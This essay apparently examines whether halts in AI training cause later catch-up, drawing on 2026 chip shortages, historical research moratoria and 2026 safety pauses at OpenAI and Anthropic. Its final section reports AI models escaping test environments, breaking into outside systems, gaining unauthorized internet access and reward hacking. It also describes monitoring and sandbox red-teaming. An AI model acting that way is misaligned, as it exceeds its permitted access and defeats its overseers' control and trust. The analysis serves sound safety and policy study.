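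AI companies can't keep gaining capacity by outbidding phone makers forever. If high-performance computing took over all of TSMC's current business, that segment would grow by less than half. After that, AI companies would need new fabs or better chips. TSMC's total capacity has historically grown by less than 10 percent a year, according to *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* (Park, 2026). The company told investors in October that demand still exceeded supply and that supply would be tighter in 2027.

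Estimates that labs' compute doubles every six months come from these same years of scarcity, so they already include the effect of the shortages. Compute might have grown faster otherwise, but nobody knows by how much, or how many months of delay the shortages have caused.

### The helium shock of 2026

Fabs use helium to carry heat away from wafers, and no affordable gas can replace it. In 2026, Iranian strikes on a gas facility in Qatar and the effective closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused a shortage that was still going on seven months later, according to CBS News' *Helium is way more important than you might think* (2026). Marketplace's *Can chip manufacturers find an alternative to helium?* (2026) reports that about 30 percent of the world's supply was gone.

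Taiwan looked badly exposed because its chipmakers had bought nearly 88 percent of their imported rare gases from Qatar in 2025, up from 46 percent four years earlier (Hsiao, 2026, *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch*). In July China temporarily banned helium exports. Hsiao (2026, *China's temporary helium export ban*) took this as a sign that Beijing expected the trouble to last.

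Yet the fabs kept running. TSMC said in its *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that it had several suppliers and a safety stock and expected no near-term effect. Its revenue rose 12 percent in the second quarter and another 16 percent in the third. GlobalFoundries, another chipmaker, expected to lose about half a percentage point of profit margin per quarter, according to TechInsights' *The Iran War’s Helium disconnect update* (2026). In November a chemist told Marketplace that she had not heard of any company shutting a plant, although one small American chipmaker said a supplier had restricted deliveries.

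Recycling helped, because Taiwan's large chipmakers recover 80 to 90 percent of their helium and need to buy only the rest (SETN, 2026, *美將氦氣列為關鍵材料 恐收緊出口！台灣「1技術」免驚*). Taiwan also found other sellers, and by July the United States had become the top source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan (Wang, 2026, *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan*).

The war also threatened Taiwan's electricity, because the island burns imported natural gas to generate power. In April, TSMC said the government had secured enough gas through at least May and was looking for more. Tungsten hexafluoride, a gas used in chipmaking, became much more expensive after a supply shock in Japan (Liang, 2026, *AI chip race sends WF6 prices soaring after Japan supply shock*). Losing 30 percent of the world's helium mostly raised costs, though a year earlier many people would probably have guessed that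 it would close fabs.

### Whether chip supply has delayed a model

There is no well-documented case of an earthquake, fire, flood or gas shortage delaying a frontier AI model. The evidence that chip scarcity causes delays is somewhat better. In February 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company was "out of GPUs" and would release GPT-4.5 to subscribers on its most expensive plan first. Subscribers on cheaper plans got it about a week later. OpenAI had already finished training the model, so the shortage delayed some customers' access to it but not its development.

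In January 2026, TSMC's management called its own wafer supply the main bottleneck for AI development, ahead of electric power, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. TSMC is well placed to know how many orders it cannot fill, but its statement doesn't show how the shortage affects AI models. A lab that gets fewer chips than it wants can serve fewer customers, run fewer experiments or train a smaller model, and outsiders rarely learn which it chose.

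### What remains after the shock

Shocks can make the chip supply more resilient. TSMC's anchored machines and early warning system have made its fabs more resistant to earthquakes. In *U.S. classes helium as a critical material for semiconductors*, St. John (2026) reports that the helium shock pushed Taiwan toward new suppliers and led the US government to declare helium a critical material. Stockpiles and second suppliers cost money in years without an interruption, but they shorten the next one.

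High prices also encourage new factories. In April 2026, TSMC planned to invest close to $56 billion that year. By July, it had raised the plan to between $60 billion and $64 billion and promised another $100 billion for Arizona (TSMC, *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). Zheng (2026) reports in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* that it had nearly 20 fabs under construction in October. A shortage that slows AI in 2026 could therefore speed it up in 2028 if the new fabs make more chips than the industry would otherwise have had. Howell mentions the risk of future overcapacity in memory, which would make memory chips cheap for anyone still building data centers.

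Chipmakers might also cancel fabs if they expected a glut or a long ban on training. In October 2026, Asian chip shares fell sharply, partly because investors worried about calls to slow down AI, according to Park. TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand and kept its investment plan. This is some of the best available evidence on whether talk of a pause reduces chip investment, and it suggests that talk alone does not, though an actual halt might.

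### A long closure in Taiwan

A war, a blockade or a much stronger earthquake could close Taiwan's leading fabs for a year or more. TSMC warns investors that a prolonged disruption could reduce its capacity and cause it to lose important customers. If a closure cut a lab's chip deliveries by 90 percent for a year, its compute would grow to 1.3 times its starting level instead of 4 times.

If deliveries then returned to the original plan, the lab would be only about six weeks late after one more year. This is the same calculation as for the missing month, but it is misleading here because deliveries could return to plan only if the fabs had kept expanding while they were shut. If the fabs restarted at their old output and grew from there, nearly the full year of delay would remain. If someone had to rebuild them elsewhere, the delay could be several years.

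Few other fabs could replace the lost production. TSMC introduces its newest technology in Taiwan first because production has to be close to research. Its second Arizona fab is not due to start making 3-nanometer chips, which are a generation behind its newest, until the second half of 2027. TSMC says that developing a new technology, building the capacity and reaching full production now takes five to seven years. After the Naka fire, Renesas needed 69 days to get its last replacement machine. A company replacing whole fabs of far more advanced machines would have to wait behind other buyers, since the supply of chipmaking tools was already tight in October 2026, according to Park.

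The small shocks are therefore weak evidence about the effects of a large one. In each case, most of the fab survived, other factories could help, and customers had chips in stock. These buffers can cover the loss of half a day's output, or even a month's, but losing a year's output would exhaust them.

Even then, training would continue on the existing chips. By Tadepalli's formula, a lab with 1.3 units of research compute instead of 4 would make software progress at about 60 percent of the planned speed, if nothing else changed, including its staff. Safety researchers would have more time with each generation of models. But if war caused the closure, governments might claim scarce chips for military use, which could leave labs with less compute for safety work too.

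## Research programs that were stopped and restarted

Researchers keep working during a chip shortage, though with fewer resources. In other fields, research has stopped for weeks or years because money ran out, a laboratory burned down, or someone decided the work was too dangerous. The overhang argument assumes that a halted field returns to its old path, and these cases offer some evidence on whether it does.

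Accidental interruptions provide better evidence than deliberate halts because economists can compare scientists who lost funding or equipment with similar scientists who didn't. Deliberate halts are more like an AI pause, but each happened only once and has no comparison group.

### Grants that arrived late

The US National Institutes of Health pays for much of American biomedical research through a grant called the R01, which lasts four or five years. Labs can then apply for a renewal, but the money sometimes arrives late even when they get it. In *Science, interrupted*, Tham (2023) found that labs with delayed renewals cut their spending by half over the period from three months before the delay to a year after it. In the worst month they cut it by more than 90 percent, mostly by spending less on staff.

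*Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps* (Tham, Staudt and colleagues, 2024) used tax and census records to compare what happened to staff at labs whose funding came more than 30 days late with what happened to staff at labs funded on time. Every lab in the comparison won its renewal, so the results don't just reflect weaker labs losing their grants.

In labs with only one R01 grant, a late renewal made staff 3 percentage points more likely to have no job in the United States, an increase of about 40 percent. The effect lasted at least five years. Most of the people who dropped out of American jobs published less than before, and about half seem to have left the country. The increase was 6.1 points among graduate students and postdocs, but there was no increase among professors. One lab head described a technician who had already started another job when the money came.

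Funding gaps of one to three months did about as much harm as longer ones, but in labs with more than one R01 grant, a late renewal had no measurable effect on employment or pay. The harm therefore seems to have come from lost salaries rather than the break in the work. A frontier lab that stops a training run keeps paying its researchers, so it is more like the labs with several grants, while a startup whose investors were scared off by a ban would be more like the labs with one.

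### Destroyed laboratories and lost colleagues

*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines about a hundred fires, floods and other disasters at research institutions in Europe and North America. It matches 244 heads of damaged labs with 244 similar scientists elsewhere. The affected scientists published 16 percent less, and the gap showed no sign of closing even after 20 years.

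The average combines two different outcomes. Scientists who lost only things they could buy again published less for two years at most. The lasting damage came from losing materials and instruments that scientists had made themselves. A 2002 fire in Santa Cruz destroyed genetic strains that one of the scientists said had taken 14 years to develop. Some scientists recovered even from this kind of loss, mainly those in older labs, who also changed their research topics the most. Baruffaldi and Gaessler think that much of what these scientists lost was already out of date, so losing it freed them to do something more useful.

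The materials an AI lab makes for itself are its weights, code and training data. Unlike laboratory mice, all of them can be copied, so a lab with good backups should avoid the worst of these losses.

In May 1989 a fire at the Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the world's largest breeder of research mice, killed about 400,000 animals and cut production to 41 percent of capacity. Production recovered to 57 percent within six months and to normal by mid-1991. The laboratory lost no strain permanently because it kept its foundation stocks at another site, although a backup does not guarantee that people will return to the same work.

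*Fire and Mice* (Baruffaldi, Byrski and Gaessler, 2020) compared publications on 43 mouse strains that a fire made scarce with publications on 44 that remained available. Work with the scarce strains fell and did not recover after the supply did. In preliminary results, scientists who had been waiting for those mice published less than similar scientists abroad and moved into topics that were new to them. The comparison of strains probably overstates the damage to science as a whole, because a scientist who switched from a scarce strain to an available one lowered the first count and raised the second. It is still good evidence that a two-year shortage can change what people study. A long halt to pretraining might similarly leave labs with a lasting preference for RL, so that they would not return to their earlier research direction.

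Losing people does more damage to research than losing buildings. Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, followed physics, chemistry and mathematics departments in Germany and Austria from 1926 to 1980. The Nazi government dismissed more than a thousand academics, most of them Jewish, and Allied bombing later destroyed many science buildings. In the short run, a department's output fell about four times as much when it lost a tenth of its scientists as when it lost a tenth of its facilities. Bombed departments had recovered by 1961, and perhaps well before, since the data contain no year between 1950 and 1961. Departments that lost scientists were still behind in 1980, largely because they hired weaker scientists afterward.

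Bombed departments recovered, but the scientists in Baruffaldi and Gaessler's sample did not. One likely reason is that a department can replace its staff as well as its equipment, while an individual scientist has to rebuild lost research materials, such as a collection of mice, within a single career.

### The pandemic closures

In spring 2020, universities in many countries closed their laboratories. *Quantifying the Immediate Effects of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientists* (2020) reports that scientists in laboratory-based fields lost the most research time, although a significant share of those surveyed reported no loss or even a gain.

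*Potentially long-lasting effects of the pandemic on scientists* (Gao, Yin and colleagues, 2021) reports 6,982 survey responses from lead researchers in the United States and Europe. Their working hours were 14 percent below normal in April 2020 but only 4 percent below in January 2021. However, researchers who did no work on COVID-19 said they had started 36 percent fewer projects in 2020 than in 2019, or about one fewer each, while publishing only 9 percent fewer papers. These figures are self-reported, and the researchers most affected may have been more likely to respond.

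Research projects that never happen do not reduce the number of papers until years later. Meirmans, Postma and colleagues (2025), in *Immediate and longer-term impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific productivity*, counted 233,289 manuscripts submitted to 25 ecology and evolution journals, mostly between 2012 and mid-2023. Submissions had been growing by about 2 percent a year. They jumped by 11 percent when the pandemic began, then declined by about 11 percent a year.

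By the fitted trend, submissions stayed above the old path for only about ten months and were about 27 percent below it by mid-2023. Growth was already slowing before 2020, so extending the old trend in a straight line probably exaggerates the gap. The pandemic also reached every country, so there was no unaffected group of journals for comparison, and some of the decline may have other causes, such as university budget cuts. Still, there is no sign of catch-up in these data, and if anything the field was falling further behind three years later.

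The initial jump looks like a small overhang. Casadevall and Clark (2024), in *Estimating the productivity cost of administrative duties and work-related engagements*, describe a similar surge at the microbiology journal *mBio*. They attribute it to scientists writing up a backlog of old results, since most labs were closed. Such a backlog can produce one burst of papers, but another would require new experiments.

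Many scientists also changed topics. *The impact of the COVID-19 pandemic on scientific research* (Riccaboni and Verginer, 2022) found that, across 3.6 million papers in the life sciences, output on topics related to COVID-19 rose 6.5-fold while output on unrelated topics fell by 10 to 12 percent. Evidently, a large part of the research workforce can change direction within months when there is money and an urgent problem. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants AI researchers to spend a pause on safety, provided that someone supplies the money and a list of problems they can start on.

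### The recombinant DNA moratorium, 1974–1975

In 1973, biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into bacteria, which then copied them. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from tumor viruses could escape and infect people. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including tumor viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Berg's group asked only for caution with other animal genes, so much gene splicing could continue, along with the rest of molecular biology. The request had no legal force, but there is no well-known case of anyone defying it.

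In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them biologists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They replaced the moratorium with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed more dangerous required more secure laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits. In June 1976 the NIH turned this scheme into detailed guidelines for the research it funded.

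The scheme relied on bacteria that did not exist yet. Roy Curtiss's group at the University of Alabama set out to breed a weak enough strain, but did not have one the NIH would certify until 1976. The moratorium lasted seven months, but researchers who needed the new strain had to wait almost two years.

Gene splicing then grew very quickly. Bacteria were making human insulin by 1978, and American regulators approved it in 1982. But the technique was less than a year old when the moratorium began, so there is no earlier trend to show whether this growth made up for lost time. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines at the end of the 1970s, after the feared accidents had not happened, and within a few years most experiments needed only ordinary precautions. The guidelines still exist, and local committees still review the riskier work.

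Most biologists came to think that the original danger had been small, so the 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments is weak evidence that a halt prevents disasters. It is stronger evidence that seven months can be enough to agree on rules. But the field was small, its leaders had called for the halt themselves, and nobody was yet earning money from the halted experiments, whereas AI developers in 2026 have billions of dollars in revenue at stake.

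### The gain-of-function funding pause, 2014–2017

The gain-of-function research discussed here makes viruses more harmful or more contagious in order to learn how natural ones might change. In January 2012, after two teams had made bird flu spread between ferrets, leading flu researchers agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. Agreeing on safeguards took longer than they had expected, so the pause lasted about a year.

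In October 2014, after accidents with anthrax and flu at federal laboratories, the US government withheld new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It also asked scientists with existing grants for such work to pause voluntarily. The NIH initially stopped 21 projects, then let about half of them continue. Ordinary virology continued, and the pause did not bind foreign governments or private funders.

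During the pause, government advisers commissioned a risk-benefit analysis of about a thousand pages, and officials designed a new review process. The pause ended in December 2017, after 38 months, when the US health department adopted that process. Under it, a panel had to weigh the risks and benefits before the department could fund an experiment likely to produce a more dangerous pandemic virus.

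Research did not surge after the pause ended. By early 2019 the department had approved two flu projects, and the panel reviewed only a handful in all. Reading and synthesizing DNA had become cheaper during the pause, so researchers had better tools than in 2014, but the need for approval limited them more than their tools did. With so few projects, nobody could confidently measure how much lost time researchers had made up.

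The government wrote a broader policy in 2024 to replace the rules. In May 2025, just as that policy was due to take effect, a presidential order again stopped funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and called for another policy.

### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–1961

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in the autumn of 1958 while they negotiated a ban. The table shows the number of tests by the United States and the Soviet Union.

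| Year | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 | 16 |
| 1958 | 77 | 34 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 |
| 1961 | 10 | 59 |
| 1962 | 96 | 79 |

The United States crowded 37 nuclear tests into the last seven weeks before the 1958 testing moratorium. An AI pause announced in advance could cause a similar rush.

The nuclear testing moratorium stopped only the explosions. Warhead design and missile programs continued, and Los Alamos ran several dozen experiments whose nuclear yield was smaller than that of a pound of ordinary explosive. The American stockpile grew from about 7,000 warheads in 1958 to about 22,000 in 1961. France had not joined the moratorium and tested its first bomb in February 1960.

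At the end of August 1961, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it set off a bomb on September 1. By early November it had carried out its 59 tests for the year, including the largest human-made explosion in history. It must have started preparing while the moratorium was still in force. The United States conducted an underground test two weeks after the Soviet restart but did not test in the atmosphere again until April 1962.

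From 1959 to 1962 the Soviet Union carried out 138 nuclear tests. Four years at its 1958 pace would have produced 136, so by the end of 1962 it had made up all the tests it missed during the moratorium. The United States had made up only some of its missed tests. It carried out 106, compared with the 128 that four years at its slower 1957 pace would have produced. Test counts measure only activity, however, and public records do not show how much more advanced either country's weapons would have been without the moratorium.

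The nuclear testing moratorium had no inspectors and left no binding rules when it collapsed. While it lasted, though, the United States started Vela, a 1959 research program to detect secret explosions, and diplomats worked through many of the arguments about verification. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It is still in force, although underground testing went on for decades. It is hard to say how much the moratorium contributed to the treaty, because the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 had frightened both sides into wanting an agreement.

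### AI Impacts' search for overhang

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines several hundred graphs of technological progress, mostly from a database of 135 technologies and a set of 21 case studies. A clear example of overhang had to meet these conditions:

- Progress followed a clear trend and then paused because of something outside the technology, such as a war or a law.
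- An important input kept improving during the pause.
- Progress then ran faster than before, because of the better input, until it returned to the old trend.

The survey contains no example that meets all the criteria. The nearest is the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, and the record rose very little until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for military aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get them until after 1958, when the Boeing 707 airliner entered service. A car with a jet engine broke the record in 1963. Speeds then rose rapidly for two years but did not quite reach the prewar trend before progress paused again. Few people were trying, and the most expensive cars cost only tens of millions of dollars. With more at stake, somebody might have put a jet engine in a car years earlier.

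Progress in optical cables fits the expected pattern more clearly, with a pause followed by a rapid return to trend. But no outside event caused the pause. Engineers couldn't build the next generation of cable until three improvements worked at once. Progress in particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast periods as old designs reached their limits and new ones appeared.

A reader proposed naval tonnage as a counterexample. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited warships until it lapsed at the end of 1936, and American tonnage grew almost sixfold between 1940 and 1945. The survey's author checked the data and found something like overhang for the US Navy, perhaps for Italy's, and for no other great power. A naval historian then persuaded him not to trust the figures, which mix warships with supply ships and in places seem wrong by a factor of ten. Another reader argued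 that the relevant measure was aircraft carriers, since aircraft had improved greatly while navies built few ships, and American carrier strength grew about eightfold during the war. The historian replied that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war. The war does seem to me to explain the sixfold growth in tonnage, but it doesn't rule out overhang, since better aircraft made each new carrier more powerful.

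AI Impacts concludes that catch-up growth after a pause is at least uncommon, and that AI progress would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one. It suggests that governments seldom lift a ban completely, and that investors and students lose interest in a technology that a government might ban again. Its main example is gene splicing, where rules stayed stricter after Asilomar than before the moratorium. It wrongly says the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA experiments, but it is right about the rules. It also notes that supporters of nuclear power hope lighter regulation could make reactors ten times cheaper to build. Costs would have to fall about a millionfold to rejoin their trend from the mid-1960s.

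A commenter at AI Impacts objected that many technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, so nothing builds up when that research stops. AI may instead be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This is a good objection to counting the several hundred graphs as failed predictions of overhang. The overhang argument predicts a jump only if an outside event stops progress while a key input keeps improving, and few of the graphs seem to fit that description. The land speed record fits it, and progress jumped in that case.

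But if algorithms now account for most AI progress, as Kaplan argues, then AI is closer to an ordinary technology than the commenter assumed, at least when a halt also stops algorithmic research. If a halt stopped only large training runs, algorithms would keep improving and compute would keep accumulating, which would put AI in a worse position than almost any technology in the survey.

### What built up during each halt

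The cases are easier to understand if we sort them by what people gained during the halt.

| What built up | Cases | After the restart |
|---|---|---|
| Little or nothing, while people or materials were lost | Late grants, destroyed labs, dismissed scientists | Lasting losses, unless the lab had other money or could buy replacements |
| Unpublished results | Pandemic closures | An early burst of papers, then a long decline |
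| Rules and safer methods | Recombinant DNA, gain-of-function research | Work resumed under restrictions, with no measured catch-up |
| Better inputs or designs ready to use | Land speed record, nuclear tests | A burst, with full or partial catch-up |

A frontier lab that stops training for a few weeks keeps its staff, checkpoints and income, and continues to accumulate chips and ideas. The land speed record and the nuclear tests are therefore the closest matches, and they also showed the most catch-up. This is some evidence against AI Impacts' expectation that AI progress would resume at the same pace or more slowly, at least after a short pause that lets other research continue. A ban lasting many years would be different, because researchers would take other jobs and students would choose other fields.

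The Soviet Union also prepared in secret to resume nuclear testing and restarted without warning, which is what many people fear a rival would do during a voluntary AI pause. It could set off 59 bombs in about two months because each explosion took an instant and used up only its own bomb. A lab with 59 promising designs for a frontier model would have to train a few and delay the rest, because each run would take weeks or months and compete with the others for the same chips.

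The rules from biology are harder to apply to AI. Biologists could list which viruses and genes were off limits, and a committee could read a proposal before the experiment began. But nobody can tell from the plan for a training run what the finished model will be able to do. A review board for AI would have to rely on tests during and after training, so it would need a way to stop a run in progress.

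## Training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training for safety reasons. These pauses resemble those in the overhang debate more closely than any factory fire or halt in biology does, because they happened at competing frontier labs. But they were short and recent, and most of what outsiders know about them comes from the two companies.

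| Developer | What stopped | For how long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | RL training on models meant for release | Two weeks | Security incident, new model's hacking skills |
| OpenAI, summer | Largest planned RL run | Until August 28 | The same |
| Anthropic, summer | Riskier RL training on unreleased models | Several weeks, longer for some of it | Security incidents |
| OpenAI, autumn | Training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days | Security incident |
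| Anthropic, winter | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks | Higher safety standard, no incident |

### OpenAI's summer halt

In July, OpenAI models left a controlled test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI also had early signs that Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the July incident, might be dangerously good at hacking.

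According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company first stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It soon restored a limited way to run code, then checked each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models meant for release.

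OpenAI's largest planned RL run had to wait longer. Meanwhile, staff ran smaller training jobs and tests to see how the model behaved and whether the new safeguards worked. On August 18, a significant number of jobs involving Astra had yet to move to more secure systems. The company moved safety and alignment work first, which gave safety researchers a small head start over their colleagues.

OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). That run was for future versions of Astra, so the hold delayed a later model rather than the first release. OpenAI didn't say when the hold began. It disclosed the break-in less than two weeks before July 30, so if the hold started then, it lasted at most about six weeks.

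Astra's own delay is harder to measure because outsiders have no original release date to compare with. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the planned release date as unclear even before the delay. On September 1, OpenAI wrote that it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release and would make the model available soon. A version called GPT-6.2 Astra was public by early December.

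### What outlasted the summer halt

OpenAI's most expensive lasting change was probably its expanded monitoring. Before July, the company mainly monitored internal use of its frontier models and frontier RL runs, and it did not monitor every run that used tools. It now requires monitoring for all RL training and evaluations that use tools if the model is at least as capable as Sol, a version of GPT-5.6.

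Detectors check the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and reasoning. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show that it is false within another 30 minutes, they are supposed to pause the activity.

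OpenAI estimates that this takes roughly 20 percent of the inference compute being monitored. Inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights, and RL needs a lot of it because the model attempts each task many times.

This cost could slow research about as much as the halt did. Suppose half of a lab's research compute goes to monitored inference. The same research then needs 10 percent more compute, so a lab with a fixed supply can do only 1/1.1, or 91 percent, as much. By Tadepalli's formula, software progress falls to

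0.91^0.45 ≈ 0.96

of its earlier speed. Over a year, the lab falls about 15 days behind, or about as far as if it had stopped for two weeks. Unlike the halt, monitoring costs the lab another 15 days in the following year, but it also keeps protecting later models.

OpenAI also put stronger barriers between its research systems and the internet, and it now applies its main alignment techniques at more stages of RL training. In September it adopted a policy for tracking and disclosing misaligned behavior and published six reports of such behavior from the previous six months. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the policy.

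### Anthropic's earlier stops

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several smaller stops before the company's winter delay. In February, engineers noticed signs that Claude Mythos Preview was reward hacking during RL training, that is, earning rewards without doing its tasks properly. They threw away three days of training, returned to an earlier checkpoint and changed the training tasks. They did this for safety, not to repair a crashed or unstable run.

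By spring, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them. An RL environment is a task and the software that scores the model's attempts, and mistakes in the scoring can teach a model to cheat. In April, the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the software that runs them. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments and put those back only once someone had fixed them.

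The April freeze applied to changes in the environments, not necessarily to training. Around the same time, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its old work, and most had done so by early summer.

On July 30, Anthropic reported that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three cases during security tests. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute reported another case from its own testing. Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own. It also stopped using the riskier RL environments for several weeks while it built a detector to catch similar behavior during training.

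Most RL training had resumed by August 31, but some high-risk environments remained paused pending human review or a better detector. Rivals learned of the halt only when most of it was over, so they had little chance to speed up or slow down in response.

### OpenAI's autumn halt

In September, an OpenAI model in training gained internet access it was not supposed to have and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI then stopped training, evaluation and tool-based use of its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company's large RL run had resumed about three weeks before this pause, which presumably stopped it a second time.

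OpenAI's halt lasted 11 days, from September 20 to October 1. Condon (2026) writes in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the decision came hours after a disclosure on September 25. That would make the halt about six days long, though September 25 may just be when the public learned of it.

OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to need to pause again as AI develops. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) describes how, during the halt, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI says it fixed before restarting.

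One flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many popular web programs use. Brotli's maintainers have since released corrected versions. Unlike most of the work done in these halts, this repair also protects people with no connection to OpenAI.

After the July incident, OpenAI reduced the number of connections through which models in training could reach the internet, but kept some for purposes such as logging. It has now resumed training its frontier models without internet access and intends to keep this restriction until it has adequate safeguards, according to Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI відновлює навчання ШІ, але без доступу до Інтернету*. The restriction could make some skills harder to teach, such as research on live websites, so it may slow OpenAI a little while it lasts.

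Reuters reported on the restart of OpenAI's most advanced models as a group and didn't say what happened to the model that reached the internet. If OpenAI gave up on training that model, the halt permanently changed which models exist, in addition to any delay.

### Anthropic's delayed pretraining

On November 30, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage. Amodei wrote that Anthropic wanted a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, especially better protection for their weights. Neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had happened prompted the delay.

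Anthropic's delay covers pretraining, not all of its research and development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026). Customers keep access to existing models. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from RL, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment. According to *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January.

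Anthropic decides for itself whether it has made enough progress. It once had a policy to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but Axios reported that Anthropic weakened that commitment in February 2026. The winter delay therefore depends more on its managers' judgment than on a rule requiring them to stop.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He wants to slow development enough to make it safe, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

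One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay was real, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and been moving on to their later training anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. Both points are reasonable. Anthropic's three unreleased models could have given it plenty of later training to do. Moving 100 people out of capability work is better evidence that Anthropic gave something up, because a lab wouldn't normally do that between two stages of training.

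### The 14-day wait

Amodei also announced an experimental rule that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei sees this as a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself without human guidance.

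The wait would usually cost Anthropic much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model would make research *r* times as fast, the remaining delay is

14 × (1 − 1/*r*) days.

The delay is about 1.3 days for a model that speeds up research by 10 percent and seven days for one that doubles its speed. The rule therefore causes little delay while each model helps only slightly more than the last, and more when AI speeds up research a lot.

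A 14-day wait after every model would matter most if models started building their successors very quickly. It would limit a lab to 26 generations a year, however fast the models worked. That is a weak limit compared with current practice, but it would give people some time to examine each generation. The lab could still get around the limit by deciding that a model doesn't advance the frontier.

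### Stops for other reasons

Some models are late because their development goes worse than expected. In May 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had postponed Behemoth, the largest of its Llama 4 models, because engineers were struggling to improve it enough. That August, the Financial Times reported that the Chinese lab DeepSeek had delayed a model after trouble training it on Huawei chips.

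An ordinary delay can look the same to customers as a safety pause, but engineers spend it trying to make the model more capable or the chips more reliable. Safety researchers get more time before the model arrives, but no extra staff or chips. A company could also present an ordinary delay as a safety measure, so a late release date alone is poor evidence of a safety pause.

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to an October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare. Anthropic restored them 19 days later.

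A training pause keeps stronger models from appearing while existing ones stay in use. The June order instead stopped people from using two models and left Anthropic free to train others. In Gan's terms, the order could reduce state hazard for 19 days without reducing the step hazard of the next model. It could also have sped up research if Anthropic gave researchers the chips customers had been using, although nothing public shows whether it did. Anthropic would also have learned less from how people used the models.

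### Whether the halts changed the schedule

The public release dates are too few and too imprecise to measure the effect of each halt by comparing releases before and after it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, the same month that it postponed pretraining. Fable 5.2 had already finished its own pretraining, so its release is not evidence that the delay was harmless. The delay can affect only the models that come out of the postponed run.

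Even when those models appear, a six-week delay will be hard for outsiders to detect. If the time between a lab's major models has a standard deviation of six weeks, about one gap in six would be at least six weeks longer than average by chance, so a single late model would be very weak evidence that a pause had delayed it.

Rivals' releases also provide little evidence about the effects of OpenAI's autumn halt. Meta introduced Muse Wonder on October 12, and the Chinese lab Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23, both within a month of the halt. The two companies must have started building them well before the halt, so an 11-day stop could at most have changed when they announced them.

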